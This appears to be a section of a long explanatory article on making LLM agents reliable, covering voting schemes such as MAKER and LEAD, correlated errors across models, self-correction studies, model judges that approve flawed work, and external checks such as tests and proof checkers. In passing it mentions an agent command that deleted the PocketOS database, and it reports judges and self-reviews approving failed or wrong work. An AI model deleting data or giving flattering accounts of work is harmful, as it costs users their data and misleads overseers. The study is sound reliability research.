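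That move shows that errors were not fully independent, even in a puzzle as uniform as this one. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Both were wrong on many more when long replies were allowed and formatting slips were repaired. Discarding suspicious replies removed some of these double errors, which Meyerson and colleagues consider more important than the small effect on the average error rate. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

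### What the puzzle left out

A short computer program can solve the Towers of Hanoi without a language model, but Meyerson and colleagues say the puzzle's purpose is to test whether a model can carry out simple instructions for a very long time. They respond to the objection that most real work can survive a few mistakes by arguing that some safety-critical work cannot, and that aiming for zero errors exposes problems that a looser target would hide.

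For agents, it matters more that the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps, so the model never had to work out what to do next. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an announcement from Cognizant, the technology company where most of the researchers work, describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names planning and generating ideas as the next things to attempt.

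Each move also had one right answer, so the scaffold could compare attempts character by character. Two good paragraphs or bug fixes rarely match exactly. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it would also make errors.

The moves existed only as text, so the scaffold could sample any number of them. Agents often have to act to find out what to do next, and a scaffold can't have five copies of an agent each send the same payment just to compare the results. It can still hold a vote among the actions the copies propose before carrying one out. That might have stopped the command that deleted the PocketOS database, but only if most of the copies had proposed something safer.

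As a first step towards tasks without a ready-made plan, the researchers tested a more general version of MAKER on multiplication, using gpt-4.1-mini for every call. Some calls propose ways to split a problem in two, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. As the number of votes increased, accuracy rose to 100% for products of two five-digit numbers and about 95% for products of two six-digit numbers. The system had to find the steps itself, but multiplication has exact answers and a standard method.

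Office work is less regular. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out sales tax, divides each case into five linked decisions, including the product type, the country whose rules apply and the tax rate. If an agent gets the product type wrong, the mistake can distort all the later decisions. Voting among ten attempts at the tax rate would not help, because every attempt would start from the wrong product type.

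### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried MAKER's approach on a different puzzle, using one call per move and requiring a lead of three votes. In Checkers Jumping, rows of red and blue pieces face each other across one empty cell and must change places by sliding and jumping. With n pieces on each side, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, a few hundred at the sizes they tested. As before, the prompt included a winning strategy.

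The models made almost no errors on most moves, but on a few they were wrong more than half the time, and usually in the same way. For instance, o4-mini tended to leave out a piece when it copied a long row of red ones. The table gives the success rates of GPT-5.2 and of LEAD, the researchers' own method.

| Pieces per side | Moves | One reply per move | Lead of three votes | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
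| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the 288-move version of the puzzle but never solved the 255-move version. Success depended on whether the puzzle contained a move that the model usually got wrong, not on the number of moves.

Extra votes make errors more likely on a move where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose 40% of replies give the right answer and the other 60% all give the same wrong one. Voting until one answer leads by three selects the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten selects it less than 2% of the time. One such move limits the success rate of the whole task, but it adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the average error rate across 255 moves. A developer who measured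 the average on a sample of moves could easily miss it.

LEAD gives the model more context on difficult moves. If the model's answers for a move disagree, the scaffold prompts the model to predict eight moves in a row, starting both from the current position and from the one before. It discards predictions that conflict with moves already made, then takes a vote among the rest. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move in the 15-piece puzzle right half the time when it started there, but every time when it started two moves earlier. So clearing the record can remove helpful context, even though it protects a model from its old mistakes.

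With LEAD, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution on the 13-piece puzzle, compared with 1.5 million with ordinary voting, but it succeeded 76% of the time instead of never. LEAD fails to detect a hard move if all the first replies give the same wrong answer. This happened so often with GPT-5.2 on the 17-piece puzzle that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of first replies from 17 to 70.

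Different models had trouble with largely different moves. This suggests that having several models vote could also help, because the others could outvote a mistake that only one of them tends to make.

### Programmers who make the same mistakes

Engineers once hoped to make software written by people reliable in the same way. In N-version programming, which dates from the 1970s, several programmers write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and follows the majority. The method was too expensive for most uses. But now that language models write code cheaply, people have begun to experiment with it again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

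The best-known test of the idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from radar data whether an object was a threat. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

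Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight were wrong at once. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of inputs, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing together on any of the million tests would have been only about one in 5,000.

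Knight and Leveson had suspected that the programs would share errors, because some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. Knight and Leveson concluded only that estimates of the method's reliability must allow for shared errors, and did not reject the method itself.

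Such estimates are hard to check when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability required of life-critical systems, no experiment can show that separately written programs fail independently. MAKER has a milder form of this problem. If a model gets one move in a thousand wrong and a choice wins once it leads by three votes, the formula implies one wrong choice in a billion. A million perfect moves can only show, with 95% confidence, that wrong choices are rarer than about one in 350,000. The rest of the implied reliability depends on assuming that errors are independent.

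### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they could easily share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. In a set of 71 models, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A developer who picks the most accurate models for a panel is therefore likely to get voters that make the same mistakes.

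In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n/(1 + (n − 1) × 0.39), the nine models' votes are worth about 2.2 independent votes. An unlimited number of similar models would be worth about 2.6.

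The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on 9% of the questions. The problem would probably be smaller on factual work, because Kohli chose many questions on which people disagree and counted the majority view of 100 people as correct.

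Forecasts show the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

These results conflict less with MAKER's success than they seem to, because voting corrects careless slips well but misunderstandings poorly. In a trial before the full run, gpt-4.1-mini attempted the same 10,000 moves twice, and no move was wrong in both attempts. Most of its errors were slips, which a second attempt rarely repeats. A false belief or a tempting misreading tends to affect every attempt by the same model, and often other models as well.

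Correlations between pairs of models can still understate the problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share that the correlations between pairs would predict. A vote can only choose an answer that some model has given, so no way of voting among these models could have scored above 94.8%. The 5.2% estimate rests on 17 problems, and the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. On programming tasks the share was 7.9%, and on graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options it was 12.7%.

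Real votes usually fall well short of that ceiling. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions and found that models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. To do better, a scaffold would need a way to identify right answers that most of the models did not choose.

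## Experiments on models checking their own work

A scaffold can ask a model to look for mistakes in an answer, which voting doesn't do. The simplest reviewer to use is the model that wrote the answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model relies only on its own knowledge, without test results, a search engine or a hint about whether the answer is right. Todd's forecast depends partly on this ability, since he expects models to grade answers that no program can check.

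### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

To correct itself, a model must detect that something is wrong, locate the mistake and repair it. Suppose a model adds up a restaurant bill and gets a negative total. It may detect that the total is impossible but not find the line where it went wrong, or it may find the line and then get the new sum wrong.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested these jobs separately on three older models. Each model attempted 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a collection of school maths questions, and then received its wrong solutions back.

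| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Repaired unaided | Repaired with a hint about the faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 15% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 27% |

GPT-3.5 detected most of its errors but corrected only about a quarter of them. Claude 3 Haiku detected one in ten of its errors but corrected nearly three in ten, probably because it solved some problems again from scratch and happened to get them right.

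The models wrote the hints themselves, and Li did not measure how often they named the right step. Accurate hints seem to work much better. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to find logical mistakes even in clear-cut cases, but did better on all five tasks when told where the mistakes were. According to *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025), even leading models still had trouble finding the first wrong step in a student's solution, despite having a correct solution to compare it with.

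Li concludes that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to repair. This conclusion rests on DeepSeek's 30 errors, too few to show that its repair rate differs from the others. The test also contained only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% for detection. Li's most impressive result, raising GPT-3.5's repair rate to 68% with up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, is weak evidence of practical value for the same reason. A working system would also have to put GPT-3.5's 332 correct solutions through those rounds, and might spoil some.

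### Self-Refine and Reflexion

Two methods published in March 2023 created much of the early enthusiasm for self-review. In *Self-Refine*, by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), a single model writes a draft, criticises it and rewrites it, repeating the last two steps up to four times. In one example, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time, then criticised it as slow and replaced the loop with the formula N(N + 1)/2.

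Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average across seven tasks. The share of GPT-4's chat replies that judges preferred rose from 25% to 75%, but its accuracy in maths only rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths solutions was that everything looked good. The gain in maths exceeded 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. The model hardly needs to detect anything before revising a chat reply, because a first draft can nearly always be better, but a maths solution needs revising only if it contains an error.

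In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) applied a similar idea to agents. The agent attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a model writes a note about what went wrong, which the agent reads before trying again. In a text-based simulation of a house, one agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug from a desk that also held a lamp, went to look for a lamp elsewhere and failed. Its note recorded where the lamp was, and the agent succeeded on its second attempt. With repeated attempts, agents using this method completed 130 of 134 household tasks.

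Much of Reflexion's success depended on outside feedback. The simulation signalled when a task was complete, and a fixed rule prompted the agent to reflect if it kept repeating an action or took more than 30 actions. On trivia questions, the evaluator compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry only those it got wrong. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, but a computer ran them.

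Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on 50 hard programming problems with parts of its loop removed. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full method solved 68%. Without the tests, the rate fell to 52%, because the model couldn't tell when a program was already right and made harmful edits. With the tests but without the written notes, the rate was 60%, the same as GPT-4 alone. The quality of the tests also mattered. On one set of Python problems, only about 1% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16% of the programs that passed were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

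### Review without the correct answer

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much self-correction still helped without outside feedback. They prompted a model to answer a question, review its answer and then answer again. In one version, as in some earlier studies, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped once they matched. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

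| Model and questions | First answer | Reviews that stop at a correct answer | One unaided review | Two unaided reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Using the correct answer to decide when to stop means the model never changes a right answer and gets extra attempts only at questions it got wrong. Even random guessing would raise the score under that rule. The common-sense questions have five options each. If GPT-3.5 had replaced each wrong answer with a random choice from the remaining options, up to twice, its score would have risen from 76% to about 88%, which is most of the improvement in the table.

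In the unaided version, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the maths questions. It turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. GPT-4 started with about 21 right maths answers for every wrong one, so false alarms could especially hurt its accuracy. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings of the request for a review on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and accuracy fell with all of them.

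They found two other flaws in earlier work. The first was that it did not compare review with voting, which could use the same extra model calls. When copies of a model debated their answers to the maths questions, they reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, while a simple vote among nine responses reached 88.2%. The second flaw was in a Self-Refine task that asked the model to write a sentence containing a long list of given words. The review prompt explained the task more fully than the first prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put clear instructions in the first prompt, the share of words included rose from 53% to 82%, and a review then lowered it to 75%.

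### Errors in a model's own text

A model may leave an error in place because it lacks the knowledge to fix it or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) distinguished these cases by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a question and a wrong answer. In the other, the model's own reply began with the wrong answer, and the model continued from there. One model corrected the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 when it came from a user, but stopped without correcting it when its own reply began that way.

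Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportion by which a model's success at recovering from errors falls when the error is in its own text instead of a user's message. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovered from 80 errors in users' messages would recover from about 28 of the same errors in its own replies.

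The models often had the knowledge needed to correct their errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. Qwen3-14B, with reasoning switched off, recovered from 12% of errors in its own replies. With "Wait" added, it recovered from 87%, slightly more than with reasoning switched on.

However, Tsui inserted these errors, and a model may find the errors it makes naturally harder to recognise. When he took mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them. The 64.5% figure therefore shows that the placement of an error can matter a great deal, but it doesn't measure how often placement causes models to miss errors in ordinary use.

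Where code appears in a conversation also affects how models review it. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had GPT-5 write fixes for real software bugs and rate how likely they were to be correct. They compared the ratings with the results of the software's tests. When GPT-5 saw fixes in a new conversation, as part of the user's message, a randomly chosen working fix had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a randomly chosen faulty one. That fell to 92% when GPT-5 rated a fix it had written earlier in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in a single reply, mainly because it rated faulty fixes more generously.

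A scaffold can avoid most of this bias by sending the work to a new conversation for review. It doesn't need to hide who wrote the code, because Khullar and colleagues found that just telling a model it was the author did not cause the bias.

### Agreement bias

Models tend to approve flawed work, even when they check it in a new conversation. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this tendency agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. It affects how models judge both their own work and other models' work.

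In one study, models judged about 1,300 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. The judges saw the task, the agent's actions and screenshots. GPT-4.1 mini approved 96% of the successful runs but caught only 40% of the failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of the failures and GPT-5 caught 78%. In one typical mistake, the judge approved a run in which the agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind but chose the first search result without comparing prices. Voting among repeated judgments barely helped, because on many failed runs most of the judgments were approvals.

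The judges improved when they had to describe what a successful run would involve before seeing what the agent had done. GPT-5 then caught 87% of failures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 76%. This suggests that the models could identify the right standard but didn't apply it when shown a plausible attempt.

Andrade and colleagues also tested Reflexion's loop with different evaluators to judge whether the agent had failed. With the benchmark's own scoring program as the evaluator, three rounds of reflection raised the agent's success rate by up to 21 percentage points. With an ordinary model as the judge, the agent soon stopped improving. With a model that described what success would look like before judging, the success rate rose by up to 10 points, about half the gain with the scoring program.

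### Newer models

Reasoning models do much of their checking before they give an answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check". These appeared in 96% of solutions by Qwen3 models and 73% of those by DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in 1% to 2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

Lu and colleagues also measured how much a separate check would raise accuracy if a scaffold kept requesting new answers until the checker approved one. For example, if a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker approves 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, then 74% of the approved answers will be right, a gain of 14 points. If the checker approves 90% of the wrong answers, the gain shrinks to about one point. Across nine kinds of task, gains were smallest when models checked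 their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different family of models. Reasoning training made Qwen models better at solving problems, but also more likely to approve their own wrong answers.

Reasoning models rarely change an answer when they check it unprompted. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer to competition and school mathematics problems. More than 90% of these later passages confirmed the existing answer, and in most models fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. This extra reasoning took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The figures exclude mistakes that a model corrected before its first answer, so they understate the value of checking as a whole.

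*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays and legal questions. A second model scored the answers against checklists averaging about ten points each. Over five rounds of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. But when Claude Opus 4.1 was told which points its answer had missed, its score rose from about 19% to 98%. Guided revision had an advantage in this comparison, because the feedback came from the checklist used for scoring. The result still shows that a strong model can correct faults once they have been pointed out.

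*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reported more encouraging results. Averaged over five recent models, reviewing their own work without outside help improved results on every benchmark tested. The largest gains were on a logic puzzle called SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. A proposed solution can be checked by going through the conditions, even though finding one can be very hard. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94% without changing any correct solution to a wrong one, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100%.

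On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, the gains were smaller and the models made more harmful changes. After a review, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but changed 9.3% from right to wrong, for a net gain of just over one point. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on about 99% of turns, and its average score fell.

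Reviews by recent models therefore do not usually lower accuracy, whereas reviews in 2023 did. *AhaPro* (November 2026) still describes unaided self-correction as unreliable, but it cites Huang and colleagues' work for this and does not retest it. Huang and colleagues' objection about computation still stands, because Stav and colleagues did not compare reviews with a vote that used the same number of model calls. The gains remain small where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, as with factual questions. None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026.

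### Competing explanations

Huang and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of new information. If the first prompt was good, the first answer should already be the best the model can do, and a request to review it may only push the model towards a different answer. This explanation fits the results on factual questions but not those on SAT, where models improved without new information because checking a solution is a different and easier calculation from finding one. It also doesn't explain why adding "Wait" helped Tsui's models so much.

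Tsui attributes the blind spot to training text that rarely shows anyone making and correcting a mistake. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in collections of example answers used for training. The typical example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. Reasoning models also had little or no blind spot, and training a small Llama model on about 5,300 examples containing many corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Training models to solve problems may not be enough to teach them to catch their own mistakes, since *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that such training barely improved their ability to check answers.

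A third explanation is that the reviewer shares the author's blind spots. A model that misunderstands a question the first time will probably misunderstand it again on review, just as copies of one model tend to make the same mistake in a vote. Lu and colleagues compared different models' solutions and found that a checker approved more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled those it was checking.

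These explanations could each account for different errors. Training on corrections, or starting a new conversation, should help with mistakes that the model can recognise but overlooks. Most of the natural errors in Tsui's experiment were of another kind, because the models missed about nine in ten or more of them even when they seemed to come from a user. To catch those, a model probably needs evidence that it can't get by rereading its work, such as the result of running a program.

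## Experiments on checks from outside the model

An outside check, such as running a program, can help more when the work is easier to check than to produce and when the check rarely lets wrong work through.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some problems are easier to check than to solve. Finding two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to 8,051 takes 23 tries when dividing by each prime number in turn, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The same is true of the SAT puzzles on which Stav and colleagues' models improved, and of many programming tasks, since a program that took an hour to write may take a second to run.

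Checking an answer can stop being easier than finding one when the claim changes. An airline's website can quickly confirm that a flight costs £200, but confirming that no cheaper flight exists means repeating the whole search. It is easy to show that a program gives the right answer for one input but hard to show that it does so for every input. A factual answer is easy to check only for someone who knows the fact or can look it up, and the results of a business decision may take years to appear.

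Some work becomes easy to check only after a lot of preparation. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). Anthropic's model Claude later took 11 days, working largely on its own, to write a 13-million-line version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

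Until recently, people had to do that kind of work by hand. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about 20 person-years for seL4, the core of an operating system, and about three for CompCert, which translates programs into machine instructions. Models have therefore greatly reduced the human work needed to use the strongest kind of check.

### Five kinds of check

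The table lists common checks, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Check | What a pass shows | How wrong work can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | A stated property follows from stated definitions | The statement or the definitions don't match what people meant |
| Program tests | The program gave the expected results on the inputs tried | It fails on other inputs |
| Comparison with a database or the world | A record matches the goal, such as a flight reservation | The reservation exists but is for the wrong day |
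| Second model | Another model found no fault | The second model makes the same mistake or accepts a plausible attempt |
| Written rubric | A grader found each feature on a list | The list leaves out something important, or the grader misjudges |

The checks are ordered by how much of the judgment a computation can replace. The order isn't strict, because a precise database query is better than a few careless tests. Rubrics come last because people mostly use them for work with no single right result, such as essays, and a person or a model still has to apply them. But they can improve a model's judgment. Describing success in advance did this for the judges in Andrade and colleagues' study.

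### Retrying until a check passes

A scaffold can use a check to select an answer by having the agent retry until an attempt passes. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, b the chance that a correct attempt passes, and a the chance that an incorrect attempt passes (the false acceptance rate).

An attempt can be right and pass, with probability pb, or be wrong and pass, with probability (1 − p)a. Otherwise it fails the check and the agent starts again. If the attempts are independent, the rejected ones don't affect the final balance, so the share of accepted answers that are right is

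pb / (pb + (1 − p)a)

A check might pass 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the agent is right 30% of the time, 80% of the answers that pass are right. If the agent is right only 2% of the time, 16% of the answers that pass are right. The next table keeps b, the share of right answers that pass, at 95% and varies the other two numbers.

| False acceptance rate | Agent right 70% of the time | Right 30% of the time | Right 2% of the time |
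|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 10% | 96% | 80% | 16% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 98% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 99.95% | 99.8% | 95% |

The formula does not include the number of attempts. Retrying for longer makes the agent more likely to find an answer that passes, but doesn't make that answer more likely to be right.

A check's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by b/a, so this ratio is a useful measure of the check's strength. It is 9.5 in the first example. In Andrade and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 mini approved 96% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones, so its approval multiplies the odds by only 1.6. If an agent is right 30% of the time, 41% of its approved answers would be right.

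False alarms do less damage, since the agent can produce another right answer. They would only slow the agent down if the check never accepted wrong work. When it sometimes does, the extra attempts give wrong answers more chances to pass. If b falls from 95% to 50% in the first example, accuracy drops from 80% to 68%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on two collections of short programming problems. They used each problem's original tests as the check, then ran the passing programs on a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which were right. For the first collection, they generated at least 200 programs per problem with each model.

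The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. In many cases, a weak model's passing programs were right less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could close the gap. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers from a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, which suggests that improving those tests would considerably raise the accuracy that retries can reach.

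The more attempts an agent needs before a check accepts its answer, the less likely that answer is to be right. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 70% chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. With the check that has a 10% false acceptance rate, 84% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. By the fifth attempt, the agent has already finished nearly all the easy tasks, so only 22% of the answers accepted on that attempt are right. Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern in their data, where models solved some problems quickly and false acceptances accumulated on others.

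A developer should therefore stop retrying at some point even if computing is free. If a wrong program does four times as much harm as a right one does good, another attempt is worthwhile only when an answer accepted on that attempt would be right more than 80% of the time. At that ratio, the best limit in the experiment was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. When the relative harm of a wrong program was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all.

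These experiments used older models on small problems and relied on tests written by people. Real projects often can't supply such tests for new work. But the formula applies to any check, including the models used as checkers in Lu and colleagues' later study. Those models helped least when they judged their own answers.

### Grading each step or only the result

A result verifier checks only the finished work, for example by running a test suite on a completed bug fix. A step verifier checks each step as the agent takes it, as the votes on individual moves did in MAKER.

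Step verifiers save work because the agent repeats only the step that went wrong. An agent that gets 98% of its steps right completes a 100-step task without error 13% of the time. With a perfect result verifier, it would need about 7.5 full attempts on average, or some 750 steps. With a perfect step verifier, it would need about 102 steps. On a 500-step task, it would need about 12 million steps with the result verifier and 510 with the step verifier.

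Checking each step can also be more accurate than checking only the finished result. If a step verifier passes 95% of right steps and 10% of wrong ones, the agent completes all 100 steps without an error 81% of the time. If a result verifier passes right and wrong results at the same rates, 59% of the results it accepts are right. The step verifier could pass up to 24% of wrong steps and still do as well as the result verifier.

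These checks assume that the agent can undo a step and that someone can define a correct one. In the Towers of Hanoi, every position has one correct next move, but a programmer can reasonably read files in many orders. A wrong step may also do no harm. A verifier that discarded every run with a wrong statement would have rejected nearly all the successful coding runs that Wang, Huang and colleagues examined. Correct steps also don't guarantee a good result. An agent could take only correct steps while repairing one of the two Django validators and never touch the other.

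Result verifiers avoid these problems but accept a right answer that the agent reached by luck. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, count a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure. The reasoning matters because a method that worked by luck may fail on the next task, though this standard may seem harsh when a user only wants a working program. The reasoning also matters when the verifier checks only part of what the user needs.

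A scaffold can run a narrow check after each edit and the full test suite at the end. SWE-agent, for example, reports undefined names after each edit, a check that doesn't depend on the order in which the agent works. The full suite can then catch mistakes that involve several edits.

### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems from real open-source projects, relies on result verifiers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark runs two sets of tests on each patch (the agent's changes to the code). One set should fail before the fix and pass after it. The other should pass before and after, to show that the patch hasn't broken anything. Epoch estimates that 5% to 10% of the tasks are flawed.

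Even sound tests may miss things that matter to a project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes it accepts. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

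Maintainers can be inconsistent or hard to please, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68%. After adjusting for this, METR found that maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the agents' patches that passed the tests. The share of tasks with an acceptable patch was on average 24 percentage points below the share with a patch that passed the tests.

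Some of the rejected patches were false acceptances in the strict sense, because they did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too long or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches that passed the tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that did not solve the problem. The main improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. A rising benchmark score can therefore reflect different kinds of progress.

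The agents couldn't revise their patches after a review as a human developer would, which put them at a disadvantage, but METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems and doesn't treat the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do. The patches came from models released before late 2025, so the gap may be different for newer ones. An earlier METR comparison covered only 18 tasks and used METR's own reviewers, but its changes were much larger, averaging more than 500 lines of code compared with about 17 in the later one.

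Tests can also reject good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 problems, and found valid fixes for only one of those problems. The rate may be higher on other benchmarks. OpenAI warns that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one specific change rather than every valid solution. An agent that retries against such a test may discard a good fix and keep a worse one that matches the developer's choices.

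More tests would narrow these gaps but not close them, because tests cover only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a proof can cover all possible inputs.

### Machine-checked proof

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author writes definitions, a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

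Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat a proof checker as an ideal verifier, with a false acceptance rate of zero. Under the formula, every proof it accepts is then correct, however unreliable the model that wrote it. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would still be useful if each attempt were cheap enough.

The most famous example concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. For about 90 years, mathematicians had been unable to settle whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof by an internal AI system that it can, with a singularity forming in finite time. According to company timings quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*), the agents found their solution about 88 hours after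 the first of them started work. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to turn it into a Lean proof and verify it. Because of that check, people can accept the theorem without trusting the agents, whatever mistakes they made along the way.

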